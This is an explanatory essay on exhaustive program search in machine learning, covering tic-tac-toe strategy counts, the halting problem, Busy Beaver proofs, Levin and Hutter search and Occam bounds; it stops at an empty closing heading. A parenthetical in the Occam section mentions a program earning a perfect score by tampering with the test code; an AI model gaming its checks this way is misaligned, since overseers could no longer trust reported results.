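# Searching all programs for the best machine learning algorithm, and when such a search becomes dangerous

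## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Exhaustive program search is the simplest kind of machine learning to describe. A computer runs every program up to some maximum length on a task, scores each one and keeps the best. No real computer can do this for programs of a useful length, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates. Theorists discuss it anyway because setting aside limits on computing power lets them focus on what the person running the search has to supply and what sort of program the search returns.

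In November 2020, a user of LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, posted *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power?* (Yitz, 2020). The post describes an imaginary laptop that turns up on a doorstep with two input fields. The top field takes a program in any language, and the bottom field takes a whole number of any size. The laptop then runs the program for one minute at that many computations per second and displays the output. One reply suggested using it to mine bitcoin, break encryption, search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and find the best or shortest algorithm for every machine learning challenge. Someone responded to that list by asking, "At what point would you get worried about AI safety?"

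One participant in the thread bet that a clock speed of 2^(2^100), a number with roughly 4 × 10^29 digits, would be enough to develop superhuman AI within a day. Another would have been terrified to try. The "point" in the question could be an amount of computing, a kind of task, or a use that somebody makes of the winning program, and neither reaction settles where it is. Telling these possibilities apart requires a fairly exact idea of what the search does.

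### Machine learning as a search over programs

In ordinary programming a person writes down the steps, and so has to understand the task. In machine learning the person describes what a solution would look like and how to test one, and the computer hunts for a program that does well on the test. Ajeya Cotra, in *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, breaks this into four ingredients:

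- a search space, which is the whole set of candidate programs;
- a training dataset, which is a collection of examples of the task;
- a performance metric, which turns a candidate's behaviour on an example into a number;
- an optimization algorithm, which is the method of moving through the search space to find a candidate with a high number.

For ImageNet, a well-known image classification task, the data are pictures that people have labeled with words such as "bicycle" or "beagle". The metric can simply be 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. The scorer consists of the data, the metric and the code that applies them.

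Most of the ingenuity in machine learning today goes into the search method. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of the weights is a different candidate program. Gradient descent starts from a random setting, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes the change and repeats. Exhaustive search tries every possible setting, rather than the tiny fraction that gradient descent tries, so it finds one that scores at least as well as any gradient descent could find.

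So free computing takes care of only the fourth ingredient. Yitz's laptop comes with no labelled photographs, and its owner must still supply a metric. The search space must also be finite, because, as Cotra notes, one cannot try every candidate in an infinite space. Even a straight line, y = ax + b, has infinitely many possible values of a and b. Capping the length of the programs makes the search space finite.

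### Tic-tac-toe, counted two ways

Cotra's example of exhaustive search is tic-tac-toe. Someone who plays it badly could still list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that scores best, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

A strategy for X, the player who moves first, is a table with one legal move for every unfinished position in which it is X's turn. X moves when the board holds 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 marks. The choice in one position doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the number of strategies is the product of the number of legal moves in each position.

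| Marks on the board | Unfinished positions | Legal moves in each | Ways to fill in this part of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 72 | 7 | 7^72, about 10^61 |
| 4 | 756 | 5 | 5^756, about 10^528 |
| 6 | 1,372 | 3 | 3^1,372, about 10^655 |
| 8 | 222 | 1 | 1 |

The product is about 6.8 × 10^1,244, or roughly 10^1,245 strategies for X alone. The second player has about 10^1,100, counted the same way, so a tournament that pairs every strategy for X with every strategy for O would take about 10^2,345 games. Cotra's search space is even larger because her candidates take the whole history of moves as input, while the table above uses only the current position. Different orders of play can lead to the same board, so counting histories raises the number of strategies for X to about 10^25,741. All of these numbers are finite, so the magic laptop could finish any of these computations.

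The game can be solved with much less computation. *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe* treats it as a tree whose branches end in 255,168 completed games, and prunes the tree from the tips back to the root. Many of those games pass through the same boards, so going through positions instead saves more work. Only 5,478 positions are legal, and in 958 of them the game is over and the board shows the result. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* (1991) lists all of these final boards. For the other 4,520, the procedure starts with the fullest boards and works towards the empty one, giving each position the best result that the player to move can reach from it. It looks at 16,167 moves in all, which takes an ordinary computer well under a second, and finds that the game is a draw from the empty board.

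Both methods are exhaustive, but the size of an exhaustive search depends on what it lists. The backward method lists 5,478 positions, while the other lists 10^1,245 whole programs. The backward method takes less computation because the rules of tic-tac-toe specify where each move leads, so it can evaluate each position once and never return to it. Nobody has rules of that kind for telling beagles from bicycles, so an exhaustive search for a way to do that has to list whole programs.

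The two methods also measure different things. A strategy's average score against every possible opponent, most of whom play badly, equals its score against someone who moves at random. Backward analysis finds the best result against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The two methods may recommend different moves, so even in a children's game the best strategy depends on how strategies are scored.

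### Programs, their lengths, and what no program can do

A program is a finite string of symbols that a machine follows as instructions. Any program can be written in zeros and ones, and its length in bits is the number of those digits. There are 2^n strings of exactly n bits, so 4,136 bits, about half a kilobyte, are enough to give each of X's 10^1,245 strategies its own number. Each strategy in the long list above can therefore be stored as a small file.

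A universal machine can run any program written for any other machine, provided it also receives a description of that other machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense if we ignore their limited memory. A program search therefore only needs to list the programs for one universal machine, because that list contains, in some encoding, every procedure that any computer could carry out.

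Some of those programs never stop. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, and no program can solve it. To see why, suppose a program H always correctly output "stops" or "runs for ever". Then one could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

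The last definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object in a fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because of the halting problem. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those may still be running without having produced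 any output.

### Unbounded computing and infinite computing

Unbounded compute means any finite amount of computation, however large, for free. If the laptop's owner types in a speed of S steps per second, a program gets 60 × S steps before the minute is up. If the program is still running then, the owner can't tell whether it would have stopped one step later or run forever. A higher S would settle this for some programs but not for others. An infinitely fast machine would be different, because it could run every step, even if there were infinitely many, and report whether the program ever stopped. Computer scientists call this hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond what any universal machine can do.

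Participants in the LessWrong thread tried to get from one to the other. Suppose a program on the laptop could call the laptop again at double the speed, and each call could make another in the same way. Each call would take half as long as the one before, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, an endless chain of calls would finish in a finite time. The objection was that nothing in the story lets code running inside the machine call the machine that runs it.

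The bottom field has a subtler loophole. If it accepts only written-out digits, n digits can specify a speed of at most about 10^n. If it accepts programs that output a number, the laptop has to detect the ones that never output anything, so a user could solve the halting problem with it. One suggested fix was to accept only primitive recursive functions, which are programs that always stop because the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop begins.

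The distinction between unbounded and infinite computing is easy to overlook. In October 1996 Hal Finney asked a mailing list how hard a typical programmer would find it to write a superintelligent program on an infinitely fast computer. Clark (1996), in *Infinitely fast computer*, proposed simulating the early Earth under all possible starting conditions until intelligence evolved somewhere. He says the number of conditions is very large but finite, so unbounded computing would be enough for this step. But he then has the simulated creatures build an infinitely fast computer of their own, and unbounded computing would not be enough for that.

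Clark also considered a machine that was merely "astronomically fast". He cited an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that 10^38 machine instructions would simulate every brain that existed before humanity. That many instructions would get through only a negligible fraction of the list of tic-tac-toe strategies.

### Four meanings of "best"

The reply that provoked the safety question called for the "best/shortest" algorithm, which leaves the criterion unclear. "Best" could mean the program with the highest score on the data supplied, the shortest program that reaches some score, or the fastest. It could also mean the program that is most accurate on new cases, which is what people nearly always want.

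Score and accuracy come apart as soon as the data leave something out. A lookup table is a program that stores the training answers and has learned nothing that applies to new cases. On ImageNet it would get every training picture right and be useless on the next photograph anyone took. In tic-tac-toe the difference disappears, because a table of moves can cover every position that will ever arise. Most tasks are like the photographs, and accuracy on cases nobody has collected is something the scorer cannot measure. The search can only go by a stand-in for it. (Solomonoff induction avoids picking a single winner and averages the predictions of all the programs that fit the data.)

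Shortness is the usual stand-in, and it conflicts with speed. A program that contains only the rules of tic-tac-toe and the backward procedure can be quite short, but it has to work through thousands of positions before its first move. A table of moves is longer and answers in one step. *The Omega Device*, an undated set of joke slides for computer scientists, proposes using a machine of unlimited but finite power to find an AI by searching for the shortest program that does X. The next line repeats that instruction in quotation marks. The serious point of the joke is that if running time doesn't matter, the shortest program that does X may be one that searches for a program that does X. Such a program needs to contain little more than the test for X, but it would never finish on any ordinary computer.

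"Algorithm" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a program that does a task or a program that learns to do one. In Cotra's straight-line example, y = 24.578x + 3.87 is a program that does a task, such as predicting ice cream sales from temperature. The procedure that calculates 24.578 and 3.87 from past sales is a program that learns to do the task, and it would produce a different line for a different town. A search scored on one dataset requires only a program that does the task, because the search itself has done the learning. Finding a program that learns requires a different scorer, one that gives each candidate the training data from many separate tasks and tests it on new cases from each.

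## Running the search when some programs never stop

With a length cap of X bits and a time cap of Y steps, exhaustive program search fits into a few lines:

```
best = nothing
for every program p of at most X bits:
    run p on each training input, for at most Y steps
    count a run that has not stopped by then as a wrong answer
    score p's answers
    if p's score is higher than best's score: best = p
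return best
```

There are nearly 2 × 2^X programs of at most X bits, and each runs for at most Y steps, so the search takes about Y × 2^X steps per training example, to within a factor of two. Doubling Y increases the number of steps as much as adding one bit to X. The LessWrong participant who bet on superhuman AI within a day proposed much the same loop as a first algorithm to try and estimated the same number of steps. The participant added that it would only handle tasks of matching known outputs to known inputs, not learning how to act.

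### A search through 340 programs

The procedure is easiest to follow in a very small language. Suppose a program works on a single whole number and has four possible instructions:

- A adds 1 to the number;
- S subtracts 1;
- D doubles it;
- J jumps back to the start of the program if the number is 100 or less, and otherwise does nothing.

A program is a sequence of one to four instructions, and it stops when it runs past the last one. With four possible instructions, there are 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 programs. Each instruction takes two bits, so the longest programs take 8 bits, and X is 8. Let Y be 50, and let the training data be two examples: input 1 should give 4, and input 3 should give 8.

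Seven of the 340 programs get both examples right. The shortest is AD, which adds 1 and then doubles. DAA doubles first and then adds 1 twice. The other five are AD with an addition and a subtraction that cancel out, such as ADAS. All seven calculate 2x + 2, so the answers are the same whichever one the search returns. If the data had contained only the first example, DD (4x) and AAA (x + 3) would also have been right.

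None of these seven programs contains a jump, but the time cap is needed because of programs that do. Given the input 1, SJ counts down forever, while AJ counts up to 101 and stops after 200 steps. AJSJ counts up to 101, subtracts 1, jumps back because the number is now 100, and repeats this forever. Checking all 340 programs by hand shows that 199 stop on the input 1 and 141 never do. Only 170 stop within 50 steps, so the 50-step cap cuts off 29 programs that would have given an answer. The slowest of these, such as AASJ, need 400 steps, so a cap of 400 would let every program that stops on this input finish.

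### What the time cap leaves out

Without a cap, a search that runs one program at a time gets stuck on the first program that never stops. In the small language, the single instruction J is such a program. The cap removes these programs, but it also removes every program that would have stopped later than Y.

For any X, the search loses nothing if Y is the number of steps in the longest run of any program of at most X bits that stops. In the small language, that number is 400 for the input 1. No program can calculate it for every X, because such a program would solve the halting problem. We could run any program for that many steps and, if it hadn't stopped by then, conclude that it never would. The same argument rules out a program that calculates a safe overestimate for every X. The owner of the magic laptop can run programs for any number of steps, but has no general method for choosing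 a Y that is certain to be large enough.

A program that stops on every training input may still run forever on a new one. For example, the program DJ turns 1 into 128 in 14 steps, but given 0 it keeps doubling 0 forever. Anyone who uses the winning program therefore also needs to cap its running time.

### The Busy Beaver proof

Mathematicians have completed one search of this kind without excluding any program for being slow. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a very small program can run before it stops. His programs were Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that move along an endless tape of zeros and ones. At each step the machine reads a symbol. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it then writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps a machine with n states can take before stopping,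 when started on a tape of zeros. For example, S(4) is only 107.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. A contributor known as mxdys released the proof in the spring of 2024, after two years of work by an online group whose members were mostly outside universities. The proof is written for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and takes about 45 minutes to check on 13 processor cores.

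There are 21^10 possible instruction tables for five states, or about 16.7 trillion. The proof examines only 181,385,789 of them because it fills in the tables as it goes. It starts a machine with an empty table, runs it until it needs a missing instruction, then makes a separate copy for each way to fill the gap. Instructions that a machine never reaches therefore add no cases. The procedure also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states.

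| How the proof settles a machine | Machines |
|---|---|
| It stops within 4,100 steps | 48,379,711 |
| It stops later, by step 47,176,870 at the latest | 183 |
| It repeats the same pattern for ever, in place or moving along the tape | 126,994,099 |
| It can never leave a set of situations in which no machine stops | 6,011,759 |
| It behaves like another machine that the proof has already settled | 24 |
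| It needs a proof of its own that it runs for ever | 13 |

The method in the fourth row also works for the small language. SJ starts from 1, which is in the set of numbers that are at most 100. Subtracting 1 from any number in this set gives another number in the set, and J always jumps back when the number is in the set. So SJ never stops, and we can show this without running it for long. For the Turing machines, the group wrote programs that look for a suitable set.

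None of these programs worked on the 13 machines in the last row. One of them, Skelet #1, starts repeating a pattern only after about 5.4 × 10^51 steps, which is far too many to simulate one by one.

Finding the record machine was much easier than proving that it held the record. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Their search used a step limit and ran for about ten days. It took another 35 years to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. The step limit was high enough to find the record machine, but Marxen and Buntrock couldn't know that without the proof.

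### Why six states resist

The six-state search has the same form, with about 33 billion machines to examine. The same methods have determined whether most of them halt. In January 2026 the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* (2026) page listed 1,314 undecided machines, and the wiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported a large reduction in February. Blanchard and colleagues put the number at about 1,214 and predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

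One of their reasons is a machine called Antihydra. Whether it stops depends on a sequence that starts with 8, where each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops if the odd numbers in the sequence ever become more than twice as numerous as the even ones. If the sequence behaves like a series of coin tosses, the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^200,000,000. But this doesn't prove that Antihydra runs forever, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a problem about a similar sequence that mathematicians have been unable to solve for decades.

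Some six-state machines also stop, but only after far too many steps to simulate. The current record holder takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. If the bottom field accepts only digits, the laptop's owner could therefore never type in a speed high enough to watch this machine stop.

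AI systems have begun to work on these machines. *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built around the language model Gemini. The system looks for patterns in a machine's run, proposes rules for them and proves the rules in Lean, another proof checker. It found previously undocumented rules for 11 six-state machines. The rules cover many steps at once, but it is still unknown whether the 11 machines ever stop.

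All of this happens with very short programs. A five-state table fits into 44 bits and a six-state table into 56, so in this language the length at which nobody can say which programs stop is somewhere between 44 and 56 bits. A machine with 25 states, which needs about 333 bits, stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. This conjecture, open since 1742, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine with 748 states stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that this machine runs for ever.

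This matters less for machine learning than it might seem, because the search only needs to find a program that gives good answers in a reasonable time. It doesn't need to determine what the others would eventually have done. Nearly all of the five-state machines that stop do so within 130 steps. But a search with a time limit can only identify the best program among those that finish in time.

### Levin search

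The capped search also requires someone to choose X and Y beforehand. If X is too small, the search misses the wanted program, and if X is too large, it spends nearly all its time on long programs. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that needs neither cap. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of length l a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the program's share. It stops as soon as some program produces an answer that passes a check. The programs must be written in a code where no program is the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to at most 1.

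*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a version for an ordinary computer that does one thing at a time. The search runs in rounds, each with a budget of T steps, starting with T = 2. In each round, it runs every program of length l for T × 2^(−l) steps. If nothing passes the check, T doubles and the next round begins from scratch.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes 1,000 steps. The program gets its 1,000 steps once T is at least 2^20 × 1,000, or about 1.05 × 10^9. Since T is always a power of 2, this first happens in the round with T = 2^30, when the program gets 1,024 steps. The budgets of all the earlier rounds add up to about as much as the budget of this one, so the whole search takes at most about 2.1 × 10^9 steps. If all programs run in parallel instead, no work is repeated and the bound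 is 2^l times the time for running and checking, or about 10^9 steps here.

A capped search with X = 20 and Y = 1,000 would have taken about as much computation, but only for someone who already knew those two numbers. Levin search doesn't require knowing them in advance. Adding one bit to a program's length increases the search time as much as doubling its running time does, so a 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps would take about a million times longer to find than the 20-bit one.

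A program can output anything, so the search must test each answer before accepting it. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* defines a problem as a procedure that takes a possible solution and outputs 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Factoring a large number fits this definition well because multiplying the proposed factors is quick. The search time includes the time spent checking, so an answer takes longer to find if it is slow to verify.

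A machine learning task also fits if the goal is a particular training score. For example, the answer could be a program that sorts photographs, and the check would run it on the labelled pictures and output 1 if it gets at least 95 percent of them right. Levin search will find such a program if one exists. Otherwise, it will run forever without reporting failure. The user can raise the target after each success, but unless a program gets a perfect score, the user can't tell from the search whether a better one exists.

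Levin search cannot certify accuracy on new cases, because neither the check nor the scorer can measure it. The user could estimate the winner's accuracy by testing it on labelled pictures held back from the search. But if the search continues until some program passes this test too, the held-back pictures have become part of the training data. With billions of candidates, a program could pass by luck.

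The other weakness is the factor of 2^l, which can be reduced by making the program shorter. Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that a search could build on solutions to earlier problems. If a program can call an old solution with a short reference instead of spelling it out, it needs fewer bits, and each bit saved halves the search time.

Schmidhuber tested this idea on an ordinary personal computer. His system first spent about 0.3 days learning to write a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, for up to 30 of each. It then spent a few more days finding a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The solution worked for up to 30 disks, and a stack of 30 requires more than a billion moves. Reusing part of what the system had learned from the first task sped up the second search by a factor of 1,000. The experiment shows that a search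 over programs can find something useful on a real machine, although Schmidhuber gave the system some instructions designed for the puzzle.

### Hutter's algorithm and its constants

Levin search tests answers one at a time, which is wasteful when a test takes as long as solving the problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces the tests with proofs. His algorithm starts from a program that solves the problem slowly, or from any other exact specification of the right answers, and looks for a faster program that provably gives the same answers. Three processes run side by side:

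- Process A gets 10 percent of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system and picks out those which show that some program always gives the right answer and never exceeds some time bound.
- Process B also gets 10 percent. It calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets the remaining 80 percent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B has found a better one. When a program finishes, C prints its answer and everything stops.

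Let p be any program that has such a proof, and let t(x) be its time bound on the input x. Hutter shows that his algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p or the proof in advance. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n tables of numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and there is a known method that takes a multiple of n^2.81. Nobody knows whether some method needs only a multiple of n² log n. If one exists and has a proof, Hutter's algorithm is already at most about five times slower than it on sufficiently large tables.

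The difficulty is how large "sufficiently large" has to be. If the proof is L bits long, the constant c is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows with the square of L. Even for a short proof of 1,000 bits, c is more than 8 × 10^302 steps. The constant d is 40 × 2^m, where m is the combined length of p and the program that calculates its time bound. Schmidhuber, who was Hutter's supervisor at the time, regards both this algorithm and Levin's as academic exercises, because a constant beyond 2^500 is meaningless in a universe with limited resources.

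Chedid proposes a variation meant to avoid the huge constants and slow the search only by a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length. But his algorithm doesn't examine a proof of length L until its budget has reached 2^L steps. He assumes that the final budget is no larger than the running time of the program the algorithm finds, which can only be true if that running time is at least 2^L steps. On ordinary inputs, then, the search still takes a number of steps exponential in the proof's length.

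Free computing makes these constants harmless, and the algorithm would work for the laptop's owner. It still wouldn't always give the fastest program, because some problems don't have one. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some functions, whenever a program calculates the function in T steps, another program does it in at most log T steps on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, and so on without end. Blum's theorem also allows much greater speed-ups, as long as a program can calculate how great they are. The functions in his proof are artificial, and many ordinary problems may well have a fastest program.

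The theorem doesn't matter in a search with fixed caps, because a finite list of programs always contains a fastest one for the training inputs. As X grows, though, the search may keep finding faster programs. Hutter avoids the theorem by ignoring every program that has no proof of correctness. "Fastest" in his title means fastest, up to the factor of 5 and the constants, among the programs that people could prove to be correct and quick. This also explains how the fastest program can be one of the shortest. His algorithm is short because it consists of the three processes and the specification of the problem, and a longer program can improve on it only by a limited factor.

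### Whether learning from data is a well-specified problem

Hutter writes, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all," and no amount of computing power changes this. His examples of well-specified problems include combinatorial puzzles and computing the digits of π.

Finding the program of at most X bits with the highest training score within Y steps belongs in the same group. The loop at the beginning of this section specifies the answer completely, provided it tries the programs in a fixed order that also settles ties. Hutter's algorithm could start from that loop and look for a faster method that provably returns the same program. Gradient descent wouldn't qualify, because nobody has proved that it finds the highest-scoring program.

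Recognising beagles in new photographs is not well specified in this sense, because a proof of correctness would need an exact rule for what counts as a beagle, and we don't have one. Labelled pictures don't provide such a rule, since a lookup table can fit them perfectly and still fail on new photographs. The small language had the same problem when the data contained only the first example. AD, DD and AAA all turned 1 into 4 in at most three steps. Adding a second example separated them, which a larger time cap would not have done.

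## Choosing among the programs that fit the data

MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. A lookup table can label all of them correctly, so no program can score higher. Only the length cap could keep such a table out of the search, but a cap that leaves room for interesting programs is usually far too high to exclude it. One participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread suggested generating all programs shorter than 100 megabytes. The MNIST images take up 47 megabytes, at 28 × 28 pixels per image and one byte per pixel, so a program under that limit could contain every image and its label.

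The table can also be much smaller, because it doesn't have to store the images. Recording one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the 60,000 labels take about 199,000 bits. A short program could scramble each image together with a long fixed number, called a seed, and turn the result into a digit. For a given seed, the chance that all 60,000 digits are right is 1 in 10^60,000. There are about 10^60,000 seeds of 199,000 bits, so some seed only slightly longer than this almost certainly gets every digit right. Nobody could find it with a real computer, but exhaustive search would. On new images the program would be right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. The 100-megabyte cap is about 4,000 times the length of this program.

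The participant therefore asked for the shortest, fastest program that passes all the tests. "Shortest" was meant to exclude memorised tables, and "fastest" to exclude programs that are only usable on the magic machine. (A program might also get a perfect score by tampering with the test code, which is a separate problem.)

### Why a short program that fits is probably accurate

Suppose the training examples and all future cases come independently from the same source. A program's error is the fraction of cases from that source that it gets wrong. A program with error ε gets all m random examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For one program with an error of 1.2 percent, the chance of getting all 60,000 MNIST labels right is below 1 in 10^300.

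But the search tries a great many programs, and one of them could be lucky. There are 2^L programs of L bits, so the chance that any of those with an error above ε fits all the examples is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit program that fits all m examples has

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

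For MNIST, with m = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound works out as follows.

| Length of a program that fits perfectly | Upper limit on its error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1.2% |
| 10,000 bits | 11.6% |
| 50,000 bits | 57.8% |
| 100,000 bits | above 100%, so no limit at all |

The formula gives 230 percent for the lookup table. More data wouldn't help, because the table grows by 3.32 bits with every new example, so the formula always gives at least ln 10, or about 230 percent.

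This derivation considers a single length. To cover all lengths, we can write the programs in a code where no program is the beginning of another, as in Levin search, and give each L-bit program a share 2^(−L) of δ. The formula stays the same. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) allows any code and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2L²/δ), which raises the limit for 1,000 bits from 1.16 to 1.18 percent. Its search tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits. If some L-bit program is right about every case, the search returns a program of at most L bits, so we don't need to know L beforehand.

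Short programs get a better guarantee because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the data by chance. The bound does not assume that short programs are more likely to be true. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) explains that the weights a learner gives to different rules need not be related to what occurs in nature. We can use the length of any program that fits, so we don't need to find the shortest one. For a trained neural network, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses the size of the stored file.

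The assumption about the source matters more. If the new digits come from people who write their sevens differently, the bound doesn't apply.

### Programs that make some mistakes

Real labels contain errors, and a program that fits them perfectly has to reproduce those errors. For tasks with yes-or-no labels, Epstein (2022) shows in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* that the expected length of the shortest program that fits is at most about the complexity of the true rule plus the entropy of the labels, which is the average number of bits needed to record them when the inputs are known. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can tell sevens from other digits, and a random 1 percent of the MNIST labels are wrong. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 4,850 bits, so the shortest program that fits perfectly could be close to 5,850 bits long, and most of it would record labelling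 errors.

A search can instead allow some training errors. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound for this case:

error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For a 1,000-bit program on MNIST, the square root is 7.6 percentage points, so a program with a training error of 2 percent has an error of at most 9.6 percent. This bound is much weaker than the 1.2 percent for a program of the same length that makes no training errors, but better than the 11.6 percent for a 10,000-bit program that makes none. The guarantee can therefore be better for a program that does worse on the training data.

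Another approach is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It adds the length of the program to the number of bits needed to correct its output, and selects the program with the lowest total. In the example with the sevens, the total is about 5,850 bits whether the list of wrong labels is inside the program or outside it, but leaving it outside gives a program that contains only the rule. A table of all the labels saves nothing compared with writing them down. The LessWrong participant similarly suggested scoring programs by how much simpler they are than the training data.

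### Length against running time

Choosing a program that is both short and fast requires a way to weigh length against running time. Levin's measure Kt adds the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so one extra bit counts as much as a doubling of the running time. Levin search uses the same tradeoff.

In 2002 Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives an l-bit program that takes t steps a weight of roughly 2^(−2l)/t. Adding one bit to a program therefore lowers its weight as much as quadrupling its running time. He intended the weights for averaging the predictions of many programs, as Solomonoff induction does with different weights, but a search could also keep only the program with the highest weight.

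The small language with instructions A, S, D and J shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose the only training example has input 26 and output 101.

| Program | Length | Steps on 26 | Kt | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJ | 4 bits | 150 | 11.2 | 101 |
| DSJ | 6 bits | 6 | 8.6 | 145 |
| DSDS | 8 bits | 4 | 10.0 | 37 |

AJ is the shortest program that fits. DSDS and SDDA, which both calculate 4x − 3, are the fastest. DSJ has the lowest Kt. It is two bits longer than AJ but 25 times faster, and a factor of 4 would have been enough to offset the extra length. The speed prior requires a factor of 16 for two bits, so it also favours DSJ. AJ, DSDS and DSJ give different answers for the input 10, and the training example gives no reason to believe any of them.

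Program speed should be measured in steps here because a clock would be useless on the magic laptop. The LessWrong participant pointed out that finding the fastest program would require emulating an ordinary computer.

The Occam bound does not depend on a program's speed, but choosing by Kt weakens it very little. If the shortest program that fits the data takes t steps, the fitting program with the lowest Kt is at most log₂ t bits longer. For a trillion steps that is 40 bits, which raises the bound on MNIST error by less than 0.05 percentage points.

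### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the language. If we add a fifth instruction, F, which replaces x with 4x − 3, each instruction takes three bits, and the single instruction F is both the shortest and the fastest program that turns 26 into 101. Every rule above would then choose F.

For universal languages, the invariance theorem limits this effect to the length of a translator between them, but it doesn't guarantee that the translator is short. With a 10,000-bit translator, a task that takes 1,000 bits in one language might take 11,000 in the other, and the limit on MNIST would rise from 1.2 to 12.7 percent. The choice of language matters less when there is more data. With 60 million examples, the same translator would add only about 0.01 percentage points.

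Someone could even design a language in which a single instruction produces the MNIST lookup table. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because the translator would have to contain the 199,000 bits of labels. But the Occam bound would not apply, because it only holds if the language is fixed before anyone looks at the data. People can still choose a language in advance that suits the task. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends using prior knowledge in this way, because the bounds become tighter if the knowledge is correct. If it is wrong, the programs that fit will be longer and the bounds looser, but still valid.

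### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. For learning, the main idea is that no method beats any other on unseen cases, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. If each image could equally well have any of the ten labels, knowing 60,000 labels wouldn't help us predict the next one. The shortest and longest programs that fit would both be wrong 90 percent of the time on new images. Testing programs on held-back images wouldn't help either.

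This is consistent with the Occam bound, which holds for every possible labelling but is almost never useful when the labels are random, because short programs almost never fit them. The chance that any program of up to 1,000 bits fits all 60,000 random labels is less than 1 in 10^59,000. If a 1,000-bit program did fit MNIST, it would be more reasonable to give up the assumption that all labellings are equally likely than to conclude that such an unlikely coincidence had happened.

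So the theorems rule out a proof that the shortest program is the best choice whatever the world is like, but it may still be a good choice for the tasks people actually have. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that real data are highly structured, and that the solutions machine learning finds for them can be compressed a great deal. This is an observation about the world that can't be derived from the mathematics of program search.

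### A real exhaustive search

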